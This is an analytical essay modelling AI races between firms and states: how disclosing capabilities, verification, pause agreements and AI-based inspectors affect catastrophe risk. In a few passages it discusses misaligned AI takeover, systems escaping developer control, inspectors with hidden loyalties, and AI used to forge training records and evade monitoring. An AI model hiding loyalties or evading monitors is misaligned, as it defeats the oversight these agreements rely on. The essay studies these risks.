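Countries would be more willing to share a secret if they could require the other side not to exploit it. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study this idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022). In their framework, each player can make a binding commitment that depends on the other's commitment, and can choose to reveal private information only if the other's commitment meets its terms. They prove that, under certain conditions, players with these options need no mediator to reach outcomes that none of them could improve on without making another worse off.

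An example shows what the condition adds. Suppose two countries disagree over something worth 10, and war would cost each of them 2. The first country has a 60 percent chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 20 percent chance if it is weak, so war is worth 4 to it if it is strong and 0 if it is weak. The second country thinks the first is 40 percent likely to be strong, so it does best to offer nothing. A weak country accepts that offer, and a strong one fights.

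A strong country could avoid the war by showing its weapons. But suppose this would also reveal how to defeat them and lower its chance of winning to 40 percent. The second country would then offer only 2, less than the 4 the strong country expects from fighting, so the strong country keeps its weapons secret and fights. Now suppose the second country can bind itself to offer 4.5 if it receives proof of strength, whatever else the proof reveals. The strong country then discloses and gets 4.5 instead of 4, and the second country gets 5.5 instead of the 2 it expects from war.

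The hard part is making the second country's promise binding. In the theory, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they act. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes revealing source code as possibly impractical even for artificial agents. Governments have no code to show, and a government that revealed exactly how it would react to each piece of news would give away another secret. Governments would have to rely on a treaty, collateral or a trusted third party, and each of these also needs enforcement.

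### Evaluators and the US–China channel

In September 2026, AI companies and governments took two steps that could supply some of this information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that called for slower development, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

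Evaluators inside a company might learn what a system can do months before its release, and they could also see how carefully the company tested it. What a rival learned would depend on what the evaluators were allowed to share. A detailed account of unreleased systems might reveal that the race was closer than anyone had thought, and in the race models a closer race often leads both sides to take fewer precautions. A report only on whether the company was taking the precautions it had promised would avoid this and still let the rival match those precautions.

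The pledges are not an agreement to pause, though. Amodei presented coordination between companies on the pace of development as a separate step. Without it, nobody has promised any particular response if the evaluators find that a company is racing ahead. In Gan's terms, the companies would have monitoring but no agreed response, and deterrence needs both. Evaluators can also see only what happens where the company admits them, so they would probably miss a project kept elsewhere. Washington learns nothing about Chinese developers from pledges by two American companies, and what Beijing learns from them depends on whether the evaluators publish anything.

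The second step followed a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November.

Each government chooses what to report through an incident channel, so the channel cannot verify a pause. It is better suited to sharing warnings about danger. If one country learned that a type of system had escaped its developers' control, warning the other could lead it to take more care with its own systems, which would benefit both. Both might also conclude that a race is riskier than they had thought.

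The channel could also help a future pause, because evidence of a breakout would often be ambiguous in practice. A country that detected unusual activity at a data centre could ask about it before restarting its own programme, and an honest rival could invite it to check. But a country that had broken out could use the conversation to gain time. In Gan's example, each month the other side spends deciding how to respond shortens the agreement's life by about four months.

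## How controllable AI changes the value of information

The models so far mostly treat the danger of the technology as fixed, but better methods of control would change it. If developers learn to build intent-aligned AI, which reliably tries to do what its developer or operator wants, accidents become less likely and the hazard factor h falls. But a rival's AI would obey the rival just as reliably. Losing to that rival could then be worse, which raises enmity e, and winning could be worth more.

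Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from advanced AI: takeover by a misaligned system, misuse of an aligned one, preventive war, a collapse after too many rapid disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Alignment alone removes only the takeover risk. They add that one risk may rise as another falls, because learning that AI will not escape its makers' control could make deliberate misuse more likely.

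Both effects of control change how competitors react to information about each other. Changing a single input in two of the published models and solving them again shows by how much.

### Safer technology and fewer precautions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a winner that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. Here the probability of disaster is instead h(1 − s), with two teams, a capability spread μ of 1, and the team with the highest score still certain to win. The probabilities below are new calculations from this version of their model, not results they published.

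| Enmity e | Hazard factor h | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Partial control can make a disaster more likely. With e = 1 and no information, both teams choose s = 0.5 when h is 1. If h drops to 0.8 and neither team reacts, the risk falls from 50 to 40 percent. But each team now has a reason to cut its precautions. Lowering s by 0.01 still raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01, and a win is now worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the team gains 0.006. The cut adds only 0.008 to the risk in the half of races the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.004. Both teams keep cutting until s reaches 0.25, where the gain and the loss are both 0.004 and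 the risk is 60 percent.

In this equilibrium the technology works with probability hμ/(2e), as long as that lies between 1 − h and 1. Lowering h therefore makes the technology less likely to work, until the teams are taking no precautions at all. With e = μ = 1, they reach that point at h = 2/3, where the risk peaks at 67 percent. The race is safer than it was originally only when h is below 0.5.

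With public information and e = 1, the runner-up takes no precautions even when h is 1, because at e = 1 it gains nothing from its rival's success. The front-runner can always set its safety level equal to the capability gap, because the runner-up cannot go any faster. Neither team changes its precautions as h falls, so the risk falls in proportion to h and equals 2h/3. Public information is the safest of the three conditions when h is below 6/7, or about 0.86.

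This protection is weaker at lower enmity. With e = 0.5, the runner-up takes some precautions when h is 1 but drops them as control improves, and the front-runner has to do the same. With public information, the risk rises from 42 to 45 percent and then falls.

Control can increase the risk if it raises enmity. In the table, if h falls from 1 to 0.8 while e rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises from 0 to 60 percent with no information, from 56 to 69 percent with private information, and from 42 to 53 percent with public information.

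### How much this depends on the assumptions

Public information can be safer than private information even when μ is not 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk at h = 1 is 33 percent under private information and 42 percent under public information. When h falls to 0.8, the risk is 44 percent under private information and 33 percent under public information.

Its advantage over no information is more fragile, because it depends on the front-runner always winning. Suppose that luck also matters, with decisiveness m = 10 in the contest function of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and that e = μ = 1. These are approximate risks:

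| Hazard factor h | No information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 43% |

The front-runner now keeps part of its lead as a margin against bad luck. At h = 0.8, it takes fewer precautions when control improves, which cancels almost all of the benefit. Disclosure is safer than ignorance only when control is much better than that.

The calculation also assumes that precautions slow teams down as much as before. Better control might reduce this slowdown, for instance if automated tests replaced months of manual ones. If the slowdown shrinks in the same proportion as h, the risk with no information and e = μ = 1 stays at 50 percent until h reaches 0.5, and then falls. If it shrinks faster than h, the risk falls from the start.

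In a richer model, competitors cancel only part of the benefit of more productive safety research by racing faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the baseline they spend half, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories didn't react, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But they raise the share spent on capabilities to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. In Gan's other examples of more productive safety research, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement.

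One likely reason for the smaller reaction is that extra effort adds less speed in Gan's model, where a laboratory has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety given up always adds a full unit of speed. Real developers are probably closer to Gan's case, so the tables above are better evidence that developers will react than that their reaction will outweigh the improvement.

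### A pause becomes harder to enforce

The same kind of change affects a pause agreement. In Gan's agreement game, suppose better control divides the risk of catastrophe by five, whether both countries pause, one breaks out or both race, and leaves everything else alone. These figures are again new calculations from the published formulas:

| | Original risks (10, 20 and 40%) | Lower risks (2, 4 and 8%) |
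|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperation | 2.5 | 2.74 |
| Value of a successful breakout | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Value of a race | 1.0 | 1.96 |
| Chance of a timely finding needed to deter | 32% | 62% |
| Monitoring needed (λ) | 0.032 | 0.080 |
| Most monitoring both would pay for (λ) | 0.056 | 0.029 |

When AI is controllable, every outcome improves, but the race improves most, so an agreement to avoid it is worth only about half as much to each country. A country that breaks out gains 1.26 instead of 0.7 if it succeeds, and loses 0.78 instead of 1.5 if its rival finds out in time, so deterring it takes 2.5 times as much monitoring. The monitoring cost k would have to fall by about 64 percent, from 27 to 9.7, before any agreement was possible, and at that cost the countries would be no better off than in a race.

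If control also made winning more valuable, the requirement would be even stricter. In the low-risk case, if the value of strategic control rose from 4 to 6, k would have to fall by 71 percent.

Gan's calculations give a similar result. When the game uses the scenario's own risks and a country that develops AI at full speed has a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 75 percent, an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost can hold only until month 0.1 of the pause. Halving the cost lets it hold until month 5.3. The one advantage of lower risk is that the threat to restart after a breakout is believable from the first day.

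Losing the agreement also matters less when the technology is safer. In the low-risk case, a race ends in catastrophe 8 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the original example. But that is still four times the 2 percent risk under a joint pause. The payoffs count only what the two governments value, and the public might well want them to give something up to avoid the extra 6 percentage points of risk.

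### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues study the same question without monitoring, in a model where two states can only pause or race. They base the 15 percent risk from racing on expert surveys. They ask how high each state must rate C, the cost of losing control relative to the value of a safe win, before it prefers to pause.

They find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the result depends on what each expects of the other. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Their formulas give these ranges of C when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the states are fairly certain what superintelligence requires (σ = 0.1):

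| Capability gap | Both race | Trust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

As the perceived cost of losing control falls, the states move towards the left of the table. With a gap of 0.1, for example, a joint pause is the only stable result at C = 5, one of two stable results at C = 3, and impossible at C = 2.

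Better control would also lower the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues keep fixed. If racing gave the same speed advantage but carried only a 5 percent risk, a joint pause between two equal states would be stable only if C were at least 6.8, instead of 1.6. A state weighs its better chance of winning against the added risk, so if the risk is a third as large, the catastrophe has to be about three times as bad to deter racing as strongly.

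Roussel and colleagues do not model uncertainty about who is ahead, but they conjecture that it would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Their formulas support this in a simple case. Suppose that one state is 0.2 ahead and neither knows which, and compare the lowest C at which a joint pause is stable:

| Risk from racing | Gap of 0 | Gap of 0.2, leader known | Gap of 0.2, leader unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
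| 15% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 12.7 | 4.2 |

A state that knows it is behind has little chance of winning unless it races. A state is easier to persuade to pause if it thinks it is as likely to be ahead as behind, because it then has more to lose from a catastrophe. Disclosing capabilities therefore makes a pause harder to achieve here, although it makes the race safer in the earlier example with h = 0.8 and no luck. In that example, the front-runner can use its lead to take extra precautions and the laggard has no precautions left to drop, whereas here the laggard can still start racing.

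Roussel and colleagues are optimistic about the direction of C. They argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures; a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity; the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in November 2023; and the AI safety institutes that followed.

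This evidence shows concern, but not that any government puts C above 1.6 or would accept losing a lead. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If developers demonstrate better control, C and the perceived risk could both fall, perhaps before the control is as good as governments believe.

### AI as an inspector

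Intent-aligned AI might also make agreements easier to enforce. To monitor a pause, inspectors would have to check declarations of computing power, training records, code and the use of chips, and much of that work is reading. An AI system that reliably followed its instructions could do this reading continuously. In Gan's terms, it would lower k, which would let countries choose a higher λ.

In the low-risk example, AI might cut k by 90 percent, from 27 to 2.7. A system that caught nine in ten breakouts in time would then lower each country's payoff by 0.52, but each would still be 0.26 better off than in a race. With k at 27, even a system that caught only the 62 percent needed for deterrence would leave both countries worse off than racing.

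Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections reveal weaknesses. Better control of AI makes this problem more pressing because deterrence then requires more openness. In the earlier example of a country that might use what it learns to attack, openness was safe only up to 0.5. With cooperation worth 2.74, that limit rises to 0.62, almost exactly the level deterrence now requires. If victory in an attack also became more valuable, no level of openness would be both safe and enough for deterrence. An AI inspector that saw everything but reported only whether a country was complying would remove this conflict, provided that it kept no other information.

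This may not happen in time, for several reasons. An intent-aligned system does what its operator wants, so it makes a poor neutral party. If either the United States or China built the inspector, the other would have to assume that it served its builder. The two could train one together, or let each side examine the system before sealing it inside the other's data centre. Either way, they would have to verify the inspector before relying on it, and proving that a system has no hidden loyalty may be as hard as solving alignment.

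The country under inspection could also use AI, to forge training records or to split a forbidden project into pieces that look harmless. We don't know whether AI would help the inspector more than the cheater, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is likewise unknown whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. They also expect that better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually let developers advance AI without large data centres, which would leave an inspector with fewer places to look.

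The same AI systems could also do research, which might shorten the response window. If the window halved from 12 to 6 months, the monitoring needed in the low-risk example would double to 0.16, and k would have to fall by 82 percent instead of 64 percent. An inspector that cut k by two-thirds would therefore be enough with a 12-month window but not with a 6-month one.

Another problem is that an AI inspector could make mistakes, whereas Gan's game assumes that findings are always true. Suppose an AI inspector wrongly reported a breach once every 100 months on average, and each report ended the agreement. A 36-month pause would then have about a 30 percent chance of collapsing by mistake. Human inspectors could check each alarm before anybody ended the pause, but this would take time and show them some of what the AI inspector was supposed to keep secret.

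A large fall in k seems plausible for routine monitoring, such as reading records, but much less likely for monitoring that depends on access and trust. Gan's k measures only resources, so even an inspector that used no resources would not solve the problems of access and trust.

### How much is winning worth?

All these results depend on how much the winner gains over the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first to build AI at the level of the best human experts would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate everyone else. A country with very advanced AI might dominate rivals that have today's systems but not rivals one step behind. Dominance might require a lead of fifteen steps.

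Leads in AI may be small for several reasons. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than moving ahead. Rivals can also train on the output of the leader's systems. They can steal the systems too, because AI companies' security is not good enough to stop a determined state. And a state that feared domination might sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

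Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's arguments are weaker if AI is reliably intent-aligned. AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into a large one. They reply that such rapid progress would probably escape human control, so no country would hold the advantage, but this is much less convincing if humans can control AI well. Their points about theft and sabotage still apply, as does the historical evidence they cite that countries have been slow to turn general-purpose technologies into military dominance.

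They reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and set a mutual race at 1 and lone restraint at 0. A country that is sure its rival will hold back is then indifferent between racing and restraint, but a country with any doubt does better by racing. Restraint becomes the better choice only if cooperation brings an additional benefit, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect. If that benefit is worth 1, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

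Doubts about decisive advantage also change the effect of disclosing a close race. In the models with public information, a narrow gap is dangerous because a tiny lead wins everything. If dominance requires a wide lead, two rivals that learn they are nearly equal also learn that neither can soon dominate the other. For example, if enmity (e) is twice the capability gap, h = 1 and luck plays no part, the front-runner's safety level, gap/e, is 0.5 however close the race is.

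Laboratories respond strongly to stakes in Gan's study of prizes. In its baseline, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by 8.3 percentage points, whereas a common rule for all three laboratories would require a reduction of only 0.25 points. The contest for the commercial prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, while raising it to three quarters increases the risk to 81 percent.

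Competitors could also reduce the stakes by sharing the prize, as in the windfall clause of Bova and colleagues, which takes effect only if every firm signs. Better control makes this harder to arrange. Take the earlier example with capabilities 0.7 and 0.5, e = 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4, and suppose that everybody knows the capabilities. The table shows the share of the prize that both firms must pledge before the front-runner takes full precautions:

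| Hazard factor h | Pledge needed | Front-runner's payoff without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 78% | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.64 |

As h falls, the runner-up is more willing to gamble, so the pledge has to be larger. The front-runner also has less to fear from a disaster. Below about h = 0.44, it would refuse the full clause and keep the prize, even though its technology would still fail in about a third of cases. Firms that want such a clause should sign it before control improves, and ideally before anyone knows who is ahead.

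Sharing research findings has a similar effect in Gan's study. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research adds. The laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule, with a 6 percent risk of catastrophe. This works only if publication is complete and immediate, because delays give the publisher a head start and private research brings the race back. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. Publishing the methods for building powerful AI would also make misuse easier, a risk the model leaves out.

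### When verified transparency helps and when it hurts

Better control raises the importance of another kind of knowledge, which is how dangerous the technology actually is. Competitors choose their precautions according to the h they believe in, and they may be wrong. These are the risks in the first example, with e = μ = 1 and no luck:

| Believed h | True h | No information | Private information | Public information |
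|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 75% | 86% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40% | 53% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% | 69% | 53% |

If developers overestimate their control over AI, verified evidence of the danger makes the race safer. When they have no information about capabilities, it lowers the risk from 75 to 50 percent in this example. If they underestimate their control, the good news that AI is more controllable than they thought raises the risk from 40 to 60 percent. Withholding good news would still be a bad policy, because evaluators who did so would soon lose the trust that their warnings depend on. They could reduce the harm by releasing it together with a binding minimum standard of precautions. When capabilities are public, neither kind of news changes the risk in this example, because the front-runner's precautions depend only on the gap in capabilities.

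Verified disclosure of capabilities is most likely to help when control of AI is already good, luck matters little, and the front-runner can use its lead to take extra precautions. It also helps if a close race reassures both sides that neither can dominate. Disclosure is likely to hurt when control is only moderate and luck matters, or when a laggard would abandon a pause on learning that it is behind. Once control is good enough that both sides would take few precautions anyway, disclosure can do less harm.

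Verified compliance helps under different conditions. The competitors need an agreed limit, a response to violations that they would really carry out, and monitoring that is cheap and fast enough for the stakes. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan estimates that even if such audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in a race would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories would also speed up. With a common rule on speed, the same increase would bring the risk down to 4 percent.
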